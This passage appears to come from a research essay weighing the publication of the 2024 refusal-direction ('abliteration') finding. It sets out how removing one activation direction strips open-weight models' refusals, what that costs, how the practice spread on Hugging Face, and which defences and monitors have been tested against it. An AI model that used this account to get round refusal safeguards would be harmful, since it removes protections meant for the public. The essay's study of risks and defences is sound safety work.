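Staged disclosure means giving a finding first to those who can fix the weakness, and to the public later or only in part. OpenAI did something similar in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, an early language model, but held back the larger versions for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It released them in stages over several months and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version to show that withholding the weights was futile. One of them also objected that disclosure delays in computer security often last only about a month.

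The obvious companies to tell about the refusal finding were Alibaba, 01.AI, Google and Meta, whose models the group had tested. The two ethical statements do not mention any advance warning to them.

The companies could have done nothing useful about the 13 models in the study, because existing copies would have remained even if the official downloads were deleted. They could have worked on their next models, and the timing was fairly good, since Alibaba, Google and Meta all released new open-weight models in June and July 2024. Each company could have checked how its new model behaved without the refusal direction and experimented with training that made removal harder. But nobody had a tested repair for this weakness, and three months is a short time to invent one. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data, which O'Brien and colleagues later found to be durable, would have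 meant retraining the models from scratch.

The companies could also have reconsidered whether to release the weights at all, but the warning seems unlikely to have changed their minds. Published work had already shown that cheap fine-tuning removed refusals, and the companies had released their models anyway.

Other people could have used the notice more easily, because they only needed time to prepare and did not have to repair the models. Hugging Face could have decided in advance how to treat altered copies, which it still seems unsure about. Government testers could have begun to evaluate models with their refusals removed, which CAISI had still not done when it assessed GLM-5.2 in July 2026. Developers of closed models could have tried to catch jailbreaks by scanning conversations for the refusal direction, as Arditi suggested.

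Despite these gains, delaying publication would also have delayed the outside checking that later corrected the finding. The finding might not have stayed secret either, because several groups were already extracting directions for harmfulness and refusal from chat models, and one of them could have published the same result. Four competing companies in two countries would also have had to keep it secret.

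The group could have published only part of the work, but it released code with both the post and the paper. Shevlane and Dafoe expect less skilled attackers to struggle without code or practical tools, although they add that a paper often prompts others to supply them. Without the code, hobbyists would probably have taken up the method more slowly. The delay might have been short, because one capable reader could have ended it by rebuilding the code and sharing it.

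Leaving out the removal experiment would have hindered misuse more, but the paper would have lost its evidence that refusal depends on the direction. The researchers could then have shown only that harmful and harmless requests look different inside a model and that adding the difference makes the model refuse. This problem will recur because interpretability researchers often show that a component causes a behaviour by switching the component off. When the behaviour is a safeguard, the experiment is also a way to remove it.

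### Arditi's later remark and the facts in dispute

In November 2026 Arditi told the journalist Chris Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn." Stokel-Walker's article, published in Transformer on 11 November, is about whether Hugging Face should host altered models, and it presents Arditi as one of many people in AI who are unsure about that. His remark therefore doesn't show that he regrets the paper. Others quoted in the article had firmer views. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, called the altered models "certainly problematic", while the developer of a removal tool defended them.

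Someone can think the 2024 paper was right to describe the weakness and still be uneasy about a website that offers the results to everyone. Arditi's wish for models that people can customise without losing every safeguard fits that position, so the remark is weak evidence about whether Arditi would publish again.

Supporters and critics of publication agree that the method works and that released weights cannot be recalled. They disagree about how much easier publication made it to remove safeguards. Arditi and colleagues thought it was already easy, whereas the news story *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that removing an open-weight model's guardrails used to take time and deep expertise. The two sides also disagree about whether the finding helped defenders, since the case for disclosing a flaw is much weaker if nobody builds better safeguards as a result.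 Finally, they disagree about who gains when rival developers or states share such findings, because each could use the same paper to strengthen its own models or to strip the safeguards from another's.

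## How much the 2024 publication added to what was already possible

How much easier publication made it to remove safeguards depends on the point of comparison. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) defines the marginal risk of open-weight models as the misuse risk they add beyond closed models or older technologies, such as web search. It is about model releases and predates the refusal post by two months, but the idea also applies to research papers, where marginal risk is the misuse that would not have happened without the paper.

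Kapoor and colleagues divide the assessment into six steps: naming the threat, describing the risk that already exists, describing the existing defences, looking for evidence of added risk, judging how easily new defences could offset that added risk, and stating the assumptions.

The threat here is a person with an open-weight model who wants help that it would refuse. Someone who had never trained a model had more to gain from the paper than an intelligence service with its own machine-learning staff, which could already get that help and gained almost nothing. Defences outside the model, such as spam filters, patched software and criminal law, worked just as well after publication as before. The paper weakened only refusal, which fine-tuning could already defeat. Developers cannot add new defences to the copies people have already downloaded.

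Evidence of added risk is harder to find. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against their steps for assessing added risk and judged six of them incomplete. The April 2024 post has a similar gap. It describes the existing risk and concludes that publication added none, which doesn't follow, because a new method can still help someone who already has another.

The framework also allows more than one baseline, including hypothetical ones. Compared with what people could already do in April 2024, the paper added a cheaper method. But others might have found that method within a year or two if Arditi's group had not published it, in which case the paper only made it available sooner.

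### Fine-tuning and the uncensored models of 2023

By the end of 2023, at least two groups had shown that further training on harmful examples could undo a chat model's safety training. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* cites both groups. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues treated this weakness as common knowledge.

Removing safeguards by fine-tuning was already cheap. One team removed most of the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200, according to *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025). Another team used a consumer graphics card for about an hour to make Llama 2 comply with nearly every unsafe request it had previously refused.

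Hobbyists were also removing safeguards, and uncensored models were on Hugging Face from 2023. Sokhansanj searched the site for models whose names, tags or descriptions suggested weakened safeguards, and found 8,608 repositories (pages that each usually hold one model) by September 2025. Growth first picked up in mid-2023, around the release of Llama 2, and rose again that autumn after the French company Mistral released a model. Sokhansanj infers from this pattern that communities already had routines for altering each new model. The search terms included "roleplay", so the total probably includes some models that nobody altered to remove refusals, but both increases in 2023 came well before anyone could have used the refusal direction.

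In April 2024, a person who wanted a chat model that rarely refused could already download one for free. The researchers' defence was correct on this point.

### How close other researchers had come

The idea of subtracting refusal from a model's activations was also public. In the summer of 2023 Nina Rimsky, who later mentored Arditi and Obeso and now publishes as Nina Panickssery, proposed it as a safety test in *Red teaming language models via activation engineering*. Rimsky reasoned that if a small change to the activations brings out bad behaviour, some prompt could probably do the same. Rimsky derived a direction from questions that were each paired with a refusal and a compliant answer, and subtracted it from the activations of Llama 2 7B. The model's answers then included opinions on American political parties, stereotypes it would normally have refused to describe, and a statement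 that it wanted to take over the world.

The altered model also rambled, and Rimsky later described this early variant as too incoherent to be useful. In a follow-up, Rimsky and colleagues could change a model's multiple-choice answers this way but could not stop it from refusing in open-ended responses.

One reader of the 2023 post called the result strong evidence that people could jailbreak a model through its activations, and was relieved that nobody could do this to GPT-4 without access to its internals. Models with public weights lack that protection because anyone can access their internals.

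In *Representation Engineering* (October 2023), Zou, Phan and colleagues presented a general approach to reading and steering models through directions of this kind. They extracted a harmfulness direction from Vicuna 13B, an open chat model. Adding it raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 8 percentage points. They also used it defensively, amplifying the harm signal when a jailbreak had weakened it.

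*Representation Engineering*, the earlier paper from Zou's group, did not report getting past refusals. After the April 2024 post appeared, one of Zou's co-authors relayed a complaint from him that a demonstration released with the paper already got past refusals. Arditi's group had not cited the paper in the post, and within days it added a section separating its own contributions from earlier ones. The dispute was over scientific credit, but it also bears on risk, because the more of the method Zou's group had already published, the less the 2024 work can have added.

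In their first experiments, published online in December 2023 as *Refusal mechanisms*, Arditi and Obeso had already suppressed refusal in one model by subtracting a direction.

*On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (Zheng et al., January 2024) studied why safety prompts, which instruct a model to be careful, make it safer. These prompts might help the model recognise harmful requests, or might only make it more likely to refuse the ones it already recognises. Zheng and colleagues wrote pairs of harmful and harmless questions that shared a verb, such as how to construct a false narrative and how to construct a bridge. The models separated the two kinds about equally well with or without a safety prompt. The prompt moved activations along a different direction, one more closely tied to refusal. Zheng and colleagues then used this finding to write stronger safety prompts.

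EleutherAI researchers had already shown how to erase a concept at every layer of a model, and had tried it on parts of speech and gender. So nearly all the components of the method were public by January 2024. The 2024 project added evidence that erasing one direction everywhere, which differs from subtracting a fixed amount of it, stops most refusals in 13 models and leaves their test scores nearly intact. It also showed how to make the change permanent.

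### How soon someone else would have found it

Five lines of work had come this close in under a year, which suggests that somebody would soon have completed the work, though the five were less independent than they look. Rimsky became an author of the 2024 paper, in which Arditi and colleagues credit Rimsky's 2023 idea and acknowledge the first Llama 2 experiments as their starting point. EleutherAI was not studying refusal. That leaves the groups around Zou and Zheng, which were both mainly trying to make models refuse more reliably.

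Zou's group had even tried the key operation, projecting a direction out of a model's activations, but decided that the gain did not justify the added complexity, according to a comment by its senior author, Dan Hendrycks. In Arditi's project, too, the single direction was a fallback.

Hobbyists, unlike the safety researchers, had a motive to remove refusals. They were already altering models and could read the same papers, although most of them seem to have been content with fine-tuning. Without the 2024 publication, the method might plausibly have appeared between a few months and a year and a half later, but this is a guess.

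Some rough arithmetic shows how much such a delay might matter. Hugging Face listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and more than 6,000 by the end of May 2026, according to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. Suppose that this was steady tenfold growth over two years, and that without the paper the same growth would have started one year later. The number in May 2026 would then have been

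$$\frac{6{,}000}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 1{,}900$$

On these assumptions, about two thirds of the abliterated models listed that month would not yet have existed, or would have existed only as fine-tuned versions. The assumption of identical growth probably exaggerates the difference. A method discovered in 2025 would probably have spread faster, because there were more hobbyists by then, and they had better open models to alter and better coding assistants. The number of models would also have caught up once growth levelled off.

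If so, the paper's effect on the supply of altered models was largest in 2024 and 2025, when open-weight models could do less damage, and is shrinking as they become more dangerous. The decision to publish therefore looks better than it would if judged by the totals for 2026. This argument would not hold if the field would otherwise have overlooked the method for several years.

### The saving for an expert

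Arditi and colleagues estimated that their method costs less than $5 for a model with 70 billion parameters, compared with up to $200 for fine-tuning. That is a fortyfold reduction, but it saves only about $195. An extra $195 would have deterred few people who had a serious criminal purpose and the skill to fine-tune a model.

The saving in labour may have mattered more. The 2024 method needs no further training and no examples of harmful answers, which somebody would otherwise have to write or collect. The second advantage is limited, though, because the maker of at least one of the well-known models of 2023 did not need harmful answers either, and trained it on ordinary conversations with the refusals left out.

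Experts disagreed about how useful the new method was. In the discussion under the post, Nanda called it "a bit worse than fine tuning" and expected it to be better mainly for people with little memory or computing power. Nanda also mentioned that a researcher who had co-written one of the papers on removing safeguards by fine-tuning chose the new method for Llama 3 70B when preparing data for a safety test. The researcher apparently found it more convenient than fine-tuning, although Arditi was available to help.

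The $5 estimate was also for 2024 models. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point's *Guardrails Under Test* warns that removing refusals from the largest models is uncertain and in many cases can degrade the result. Anthropic spent about $4,400 removing refusals from GLM-5.3's weights, nearly 900 times the 2024 estimate. For the models that would help an attacker most, the method is more expensive and more complicated than the 2024 estimate implies.

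### What happens when others automate the work

A small saving for one expert can still have a large effect if it leads experts to alter more models. Altered weights cost almost nothing to copy, so even in 2023 one person with a graphics card could supply everybody else. This was the core of Nanda's original reasoning, but it applies only to models that somebody has altered. With $1,000 for computing, a hobbyist could fine-tune five 70-billion-parameter models at $200 each, or remove the refusal direction from 200 of them at $5 each, which is enough for every popular release and many obscure ones.

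A few prolific uploaders can matter more than thousands of occasional ones. In Sokhansanj's data, 60.6% of all recorded downloads came from five accounts, and one account hosted 1,593 of the 8,608 repositories. Many of these repositories are probably other people's altered models, converted to run on home computers. This conversion is a kind of automation, since it lets ordinary users run a specialist's experiment.

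Software later made the alteration step easier too. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that removing a model's guardrails used to require a senior data scientist at a leading lab and now takes a laptop costing about $400. Schwartz exaggerates how hard it used to be, since hobbyists were already doing it in 2023, and a cheap laptop cannot hold the largest models. But clearly more people can now alter a small model.

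Kapoor and colleagues judged that open image models considerably increased the risk of fake sexual images of real people, even though people could already make them with Photoshop. This was partly because people without any skill can use a suitably tuned model once someone shares it. They found that automated searches for software flaws added little risk at the time, since attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the new ones too. Removing refusals falls between these two cases. Automation let unskilled people do it themselves, but they could already download a model with its refusals removed.

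It is also unclear how much of the later software's effect is due to the paper. The software's developers made their own decisions, the best-known program became popular only in early 2026, and someone could have automated fine-tuning in the same way. Still, a method that needs no training run is easier to package as software, and Arditi's group released code with it. "Marginally lowers the bar" fairly describes the paper's effect for experts in June 2024. The eventual effect for people with no expertise was probably larger, and the group could not have measured it in advance.

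### Evidence that would isolate the paper's effect

The rising number of altered models can't show how much the paper added, because strong open models were also being released at the time. Sokhansanj found that the number grew fastest in the second half of 2024, just after the paper came out. But Meta had released Llama 3 nine days before the forum post, and several other strong open models followed that year. Sokhansanj also found that growth slowed in 2025, and suggests this was because developers were releasing fewer notable models to alter.

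Hugging Face was growing too. It had about 700,000 language models in June 2024, according to *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime. Sokhansanj counted more than two million models of all kinds there in September 2025. If those figures are roughly comparable, altered models would have had to almost triple in number to keep the same share of the site.

NPR reported that the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center, a research consortium at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, found that abliterated models now outnumber those altered in other ways. The 2024 method has therefore become the usual way to alter models, but the finding does not show how many altered models exist because of it, since some of their makers would otherwise have used fine-tuning.

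As a hypothetical example, suppose hobbyists used to post 100 fine-tuned uncensored models a month and now post 40 fine-tuned and 160 abliterated ones. Abliterated models now make up 80% of the total, but the total has risen by only 100, and 60 of the abliterated models may have replaced fine-tuned ones. If developers also released twice as many base models over the same period, the increase could have happened without the paper.

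Sorting models by method takes a lot of work. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* estimates that each model takes at least ten minutes to install, so installing 700,000 of them one after another would take more than 13 years, not counting the time to test them. The study suggests using metadata instead, including a model's name, its maker's description of how it was built, and the data used to train it. That should identify many fine-tuned models, because their descriptions mention a training dataset, which the description of an abliterated model need not do. This approach depends on uploaders describing their work honestly, and some conceal which model they started from.

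The most useful comparison would be between similar base models released before and after April 2024. For each model, a researcher would record how soon the first altered copy appeared, how many followed, which method their makers used and how often people downloaded them. If the paper mattered a great deal, many of the later uploaders should never have posted a fine-tuned uncensored model before, and altered copies should exist for unpopular models that nobody would have spent $200 on. If it mattered little, the same accounts should have switched methods and kept uploading at about the same pace. A second jump in early 2026 would more likely be due to the automated software than to the paper. A researcher could start with Sokhansanj's records, which already include owners, creation dates and tags.

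## Whether the finding has improved safeguards

Removing refusals became easier after April 2024, and the case for publishing the finding depends partly on what defenders gained from it. In September 2024, only five months after the forum post, a group based largely at Meta, whose Llama models Arditi's team had tested, proposed a way to train models to keep refusing when the refusal direction is removed. Several other groups have since built defences or tests on the finding. It is less clear whether any of this work protects the models that people download.

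### Training a model to refuse without the direction

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues credit the 2024 finding in the abstract of *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024), and their whole method depends on it. They first measured how four kinds of jailbreak shift the activations of three chat models. For each kind, they compared a model's average activations on plain harmful requests with its average activations on the jailbroken versions of the same requests. The shift was largely opposite to the refusal direction. When they reset the component along that direction to its usual value for harmful requests, the jailbreaks mostly stopped working. Arditi and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with one suffix on one small model, so the new result made the pattern look much more general.

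Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks while it learns. It normally takes a lot of computation, because the developer has to search for new attacks throughout the training. If most jailbreaks weaken the refusal direction, the developer can skip the search and remove that direction instead. ReFAT, the method from Yu's group, fine-tunes a model on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and about as many harmless ones paired with helpful answers. For some of the harmful requests, it removes the refusal direction from the activations during training, so the model has to learn to refuse without it. The direction changes as the weights change, so ReFAT recomputes it every four training steps.

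The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered once the researchers had removed the direction.

| Model | Original | Ordinary refusal training | Best earlier adversarial training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3 | 50.8 | 36.5 | 10.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6 | 70.0 | 44.6 | 21.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8 | 44.2 | 64.4 | 18.8 |

Ordinary refusal training is the most informative comparison for ReFAT, because it used the same examples but left the direction in place. ReFAT changed MMLU scores by at most 0.7 points. It also helped against jailbreaks that change only the prompt. On Gemma, it reduced the success rate of adversarial suffixes from 61.4% to 11.6%, and the other two models improved too. ReFAT needed about 1.5 times the forward computation of ordinary fine-tuning, while one of the earlier methods needed more than 2,500 forward passes per training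 step. Some jailbreaks still worked, particularly in languages other than English. Yu and colleagues suggest computing the direction from a more varied set of requests.

### Longer refusals

*An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) also starts from the 2024 finding, but changes the content of the model's refusals. Chat models tend to refuse in a short formula, "I cannot provide" followed by the topic. The researchers suspected that this uniformity concentrates refusal in one direction. They had GPT-4o write longer refusals to 4,289 harmful requests, each with a neutral overview of the topic, a clear refusal and an ethical reason. The response to a question about how to fake the sender of an email, for instance, gives a general explanation of email spoofing, a refusal to help and a description of whom spoofing hurts. The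 researchers mixed these refusals with 5,711 ordinary instructions and answers, and fine-tuned three small models on the combined data.

| Model | Refusals, original model | Refusals, retrained model | MMLU, retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100 → 20.7 | 100 → 92.7 | 46.4 → 41.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 93.1 → 15.1 | 100 → 90.9 | 65.0 → 64.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 93.8 → 13.6 | 100 → 96.7 | 59.6 → 54.4 |

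Each cell gives the percentage before and after removing the direction. The retraining itself lowered MMLU scores by at most 1.3 points. In two of the three models, removing the direction afterwards lowered them by about five more points, so an attacker would get a model that still mostly refuses and answers fewer questions correctly.

The reason for the improvement is less certain than the improvement itself. The main results compare the retrained models only with the originals, which had no extra refusal training, so some of the gain could come from seeing thousands more refusals, whatever their length. In the ReFAT study, ordinary refusal training more than halved the damage to Gemma but did almost nothing for Llama 3. Abu Shairah and colleagues also measured how far apart harmful and harmless requests lie inside the models. In the smallest Qwen model, removing the direction shrank that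 distance by 38% before retraining and by only 13% after it, as one would expect if the longer refusals had spread the signal out. The change was smaller in Llama 2, from 26% to 18%.

### How these defences fare in other hands

An inventor's own test of a defence is weak evidence that it works, because the inventor chooses the attacks. In November 2026, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues at the bank JPMorgan Chase published a much broader comparison in *INSEP*. They retrained seven defences on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters and ran five attacks on each, four of which edit the weights.

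Brugere and colleagues also scored the defences differently, because a model that produces gibberish or refuses everything looks very safe on a test that counts only harmful answers. One defended model in the comparison gave almost no harmful answers but refused 86% of innocent requests. Their score multiplied three numbers, each between 0 and 1: how harmless the model stayed under attack; its lowest score among coherence, answering the question asked, and accepting innocent requests; and the share of its MMLU accuracy that it kept.

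ReFAT did badly, averaging 0.39 against 0.47 for models with no added defence. It scored below the undefended model on five of the eight. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the harm score after simple removal of the direction was 0.80 without a defence and 0.73 with ReFAT, a much smaller improvement than Yu's group had reported on other models. The comparison used each defence's published settings, and tuning later improved most of the defences tried, so ReFAT may do better with tuning. But a developer who applied it to a new model with the published settings could not be sure it would work.

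*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes another defence built on the finding. Like ReFAT, it includes removal of the refusal direction in the model's safety training. Its inventors reported a modest 10% to 20% cut in the success of the attacks they tried. It averaged 0.56 in the JPMorgan comparison, the same as representation rerouting, an older defence that pushes a model's activations on harmful material away from their usual course and does not use the refusal direction. By this measure, knowing about the direction had not yet given defenders much of an advantage.

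INSEP, the defence that Brugere's group proposes, averaged 0.80. The other defences teach a model to cope without the direction. INSEP tries to stop the direction from being informative in the first place. Let $p$ be how far a request's activation extends along the direction. The training reduces

$$d = \frac{(\bar{p}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{p}_{\text{harmless}})^2}{\text{var}(p_{\text{harmful}}) + \text{var}(p_{\text{harmless}})}$$

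Suppose harmful requests average 10 along the direction and harmless ones 2, each with a variance of 4. Then $d = (10-2)^2/(4+4) = 8$, and the two groups hardly overlap. If training moves the averages to 6 and 5, $d$ falls to $1/8$, and a difference of means picks up mostly noise. Training cannot lower $d$ just by shrinking all the activations, because halving every number leaves $d$ unchanged. Other parts of the training preserve the model's original refusals and helpful answers, so refusal has to depend on something that removing this direction doesn't affect.

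This is the most promising result so far, but it comes from the group that invented the defence. One of the five attacks is a type that only INSEP had trained against. The attackers' example requests largely overlapped with INSEP's training data, and nobody in the study adapted an attack to the defended model. Brugere and colleagues say that they make one family of attacks harder but have not shown that removal is impossible. They also left out harmful fine-tuning, the older way of removing refusals.

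### Training against tampering

The best-known attempt to resist fine-tuning dates from August 2024. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, set out to build safeguards that would survive hundreds of steps of hostile training, a goal some researchers thought unattainable. Their method, TAR, does not use the refusal direction. At each step it simulates a fine-tuning attack on the current weights $\theta$, checks how safe the attacked version is, and adjusts the original so that the attacked version would have been safer:

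$$\min_{\theta}\; \lambda_1\, \mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{safety}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_2\, L_{\text{ability}}(\theta)$$

The first term is the average safety loss after a simulated attack, and the second penalises any loss of ordinary ability. The choice of safety loss mattered a great deal when the aim was to withhold dangerous knowledge. Rewarding the model for making the attacker's errors as large as possible produced huge errors for the first few steps, but the attacker then recovered. The simulated attacker was hindered throughout when the model was instead rewarded for staying uncertain. Tamirisa and colleagues tested the result against up to 26 attacks and reported far greater resistance than with earlier methods.

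*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) later tested attacks on 21 open-weight models, including ReFAT and TAR versions of Llama 3 8B released by the methods' inventors. It searched over many settings for each attack and counted only results that left the model's general ability mostly intact. All 21 models could be pushed above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. TAR lowered Llama 3's worst-case harmfulness score by 0.12, but it also reduced the model's score on a hard knowledge test from about 45% to 18% before any attack. Most of the attacks used fine-tuning, which ReFAT was not designed to resist, so the results are stronger evidence against TAR's claims than against ReFAT's.

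Kuo and colleagues found that models protected by TAR and a second defence against fine-tuning could still lose much of their refusal without any fine-tuning. Harmful compliance rose from mostly under 10% to between 16% and 96%. The 2024 finding helped defenders here by exposing a gap in their testing. Both defences were designed to stop an attacker from teaching the model something harmful, but the models already had plenty of harmful knowledge that they were only refusing to share.

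Other tamper-resistant methods have the same trouble lasting. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15 methods and tested six on four models. In all 72 runs with a defence, the model ended up more harmful than it had been at release. One defence did keep harmfulness low on one model throughout, and in some runs the attacker gained harmful answers only by damaging the model's general ability. But a developer has to commit to a defence before release, and the attacker decides afterwards how much effort to put in. Casper and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, observe that a defence's inventors often report resistance to thousands of steps of hostile training, while outside testers have confirmed only several hundred.

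### Knowledge the model never had

In their experiments, O'Brien and colleagues avoided this contest by filtering dangerous material out of the training data. Their paper does not cite the 2024 refusal work, so the success of the filtering cannot count as a benefit of publishing that work.

Filtering lasts longer because an attacker has to obtain the missing knowledge and put it back into the model, whereas removing a refusal needs only enough examples to locate a signal that is already there. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that computing power is not much of an obstacle, since their longest attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. They expect the limit to be data. The public biology material they used came from a project whose datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and its makers had chosen it to be fairly harmless. A truly dangerous equivalent would presumably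 be harder to assemble, but nobody has measured how much harder, or how well a model would learn from it.

Filtering also withstands harmless fine-tuning better than safeguards added after the main training. Companies routinely fine-tune open-weight models on their own documents. When the group trained its models further on Wikipedia text, the added safeguards quickly failed, while the filtered models' scores on the biology tests did not improve.

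Researchers have since tried to do more than leave dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien's group trained some models on deliberately false biology but found no convincing benefit, and the false documents often raised the test scores they were meant to lower. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success. At intervals during the main training, they adjusted the model to predict medical text worse, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. To make a one-billion-parameter model trained this way match an unfiltered one, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone. That increase is worth having if attackers are limited mainly by a shortage of data, but the experiment would need repeating on a model large enough to be useful.

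Some released biology models have already been trained on filtered data. The developers of Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, and the open version of the protein model ESM3 was trained without a large set of viral proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that nobody had tested how well this kind of safeguard resists tampering in biological models, and aims to measure it. Several leading developers of chat models have mentioned filtering, but O'Brien's group found that none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked that it worked.

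Filtering training data does not stop a model from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt. When O'Brien's group asked biology questions with the relevant abstract attached, the filtered models did well. Adding a form of representation rerouting made them fail those questions too, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. This weakness may matter less than it seems, since a person who can find the right paper could also read it, but a model still helps a novice by explaining the paper.

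Filtering does not produce good behaviour either. Models trained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to jailbreak than models that saw it. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that precise facts come from a small set of documents, while a willingness to be abusive or to comply with a harmful request can arise from almost any text. For some skills, there may also be no separate body of text to remove. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) warns that filtering is hard to get right for dual-use information, but still judges it safer than the safeguards that developers add later. Hacking is probably the worst case, because a model has to understand a browser flaw to repair it, and few developers would sell a coding assistant that couldn't. Filtering may therefore help least with hacking, even though the strongest evidence of dangerous ability in open-weight models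 comes from GLM-5.3's exploits.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks filtering among the most durable defences but advises developers to combine it with others. It points out that researchers don't yet know which training content produces which abilities.

### Using the direction to check other safeguards

The finding has been more dependable for measuring refusal than for building defences. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) builds on it to study why models refuse less reliably outside English. The study tested three open-weight models on 385 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless counterpart, in 18 languages and several kinds of rewording. Refusal fell sharply, rather than gradually, as training data for a language became scarcer. Llama 3.1 mostly refused in 80% of the combinations of language and rewording for the languages with the most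 training data, 75% for the next group and 31% for the third. The other two models showed a similar drop at the same point.

Looking inside the model, Ifebi and colleagues found that in the third group a simple classifier could still tell harmful translated requests from harmless ones. The signal of harm was present but too weak along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal. In some of the least-resourced languages, the signal of harm had itself faded. Counting refusals would not have distinguished these two faults, which need different repairs. A developer might only need to extend refusal training to the language to fix the first, but the second requires the model to understand the language better before refusal training can do much. The diagnosis strongly suggests where to start, but only an actual repair would confirm it.

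*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, November 2026) used the same tool to examine safety tests. Developers often measure a model's hazardous knowledge with a public set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The study compared how two models responded to these questions in multiple-choice and open form. Llama 3.1 8B refused many of the open versions but almost none of the multiple-choice ones. It chose the right letter about as often for questions it usually refused in open form as for the rest.

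Llama's activations showed little sign of refusal when questions it usually refused in open form were posed as multiple choice. Their cosine similarity to the refusal direction fell from about 0.11 to about 0.036, close to the 0.03 for harmless text. Silencing the attention heads most responsible for picking a letter slightly increased the signs of refusal, which suggests that choosing an answer competes with refusing. The second model, Qwen3 8B, refused too rarely for the comparison to be more than suggestive.

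A multiple-choice score therefore shows whether a model has the knowledge, not whether it would refuse a real request. Multiple choice is a sensible way to evaluate filtering, as O'Brien's group did, provided the questions are sound. The group found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the biology questions, where random guessing would score 25%, and removed the questions that models could guess. Multiple choice is a bad way to evaluate refusal training, and the score would mislead a regulator who read it as a general measure of safety.

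### Hosted models and downloaded ones

A company that hosts a model, unlike one that releases the weights, can read activations during a conversation, as Arditi suggested, and look for signs of harm that the model fails to act on. The multilingual results strengthen the case for this, because the signal of harm was often readable when the model had failed to refuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted that such tools have seen little use in production, though some of the frontier labs' work on them may be private. Such a monitor should not be the only safeguard. Brugere and colleagues cite research in which activations changed enough to escape a classifier while the model's behaviour stayed the same.

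None of this helps with private copies, whose users can leave a monitor off. Protecting released models may even make hosted ones harder to monitor. INSEP protects a released model by making harmful and harmless requests hard to tell apart along the refusal direction, so a host who monitors that direction would lose part of the signal. Monitoring other directions might still work, but nobody seems to have tested a monitor on a model defended this way.

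If ReFAT's gains against jailbreak prompts can be made reliable, they would apply to ordinary users of both kinds of model, because most people who download a model never alter its weights. Protection against people who do alter them depends on developers adopting an effective defence before release. There is little sign yet that developers are doing this. In December 2026, the open-weight models that Siu and colleagues tested still lost nearly all their refusals, more than two years after the first defence built on the finding appeared.

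## What rival developers and states would gain from shared findings

A good defence against the removal of refusals would protect the public only if nearly every developer of strong open-weight models used it. Those developers include Z.ai in Beijing, which made GLM-5.3. An American group with a working defence would therefore have good reason to want Z.ai to adopt it, even if the group would generally rather not help a Chinese company.

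### What rivals can share at low risk

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) argues that the danger of working with a rival on AI safety depends on the kind of research. It first explains why rivals cooperate on sensitive technology. Some threats cross borders and no country can manage them alone, which is why the United States and China agreed to act together against money laundering through cryptocurrency. Rivals also want to avoid alarming each other by accident. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let each other's unarmed aircraft observe their territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. A country may also give a rival a technology because the country itself is safer if both have it.

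Bucknall and colleagues weigh these benefits against four risks. Joint research might advance AI capabilities everywhere, including dangerous ones. It might help a rival catch up or pull ahead. It might expose other secrets, for example if partners studying AI cyberattacks had to describe their own countries' networks. Finally, it might give a malicious partner a chance to do harm, such as by planting a backdoor in shared software.

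They then rate four areas of research against these risks:

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival in particular | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
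| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification means checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as those for reporting accidents, and they score well because they mostly record what all sides already know. Infrastructure includes shared computers and research software. Using expert judgement rather than measurement, Bucknall and colleagues rate verification and protocols as the easier areas for rivals, but they don't advise against the other two.

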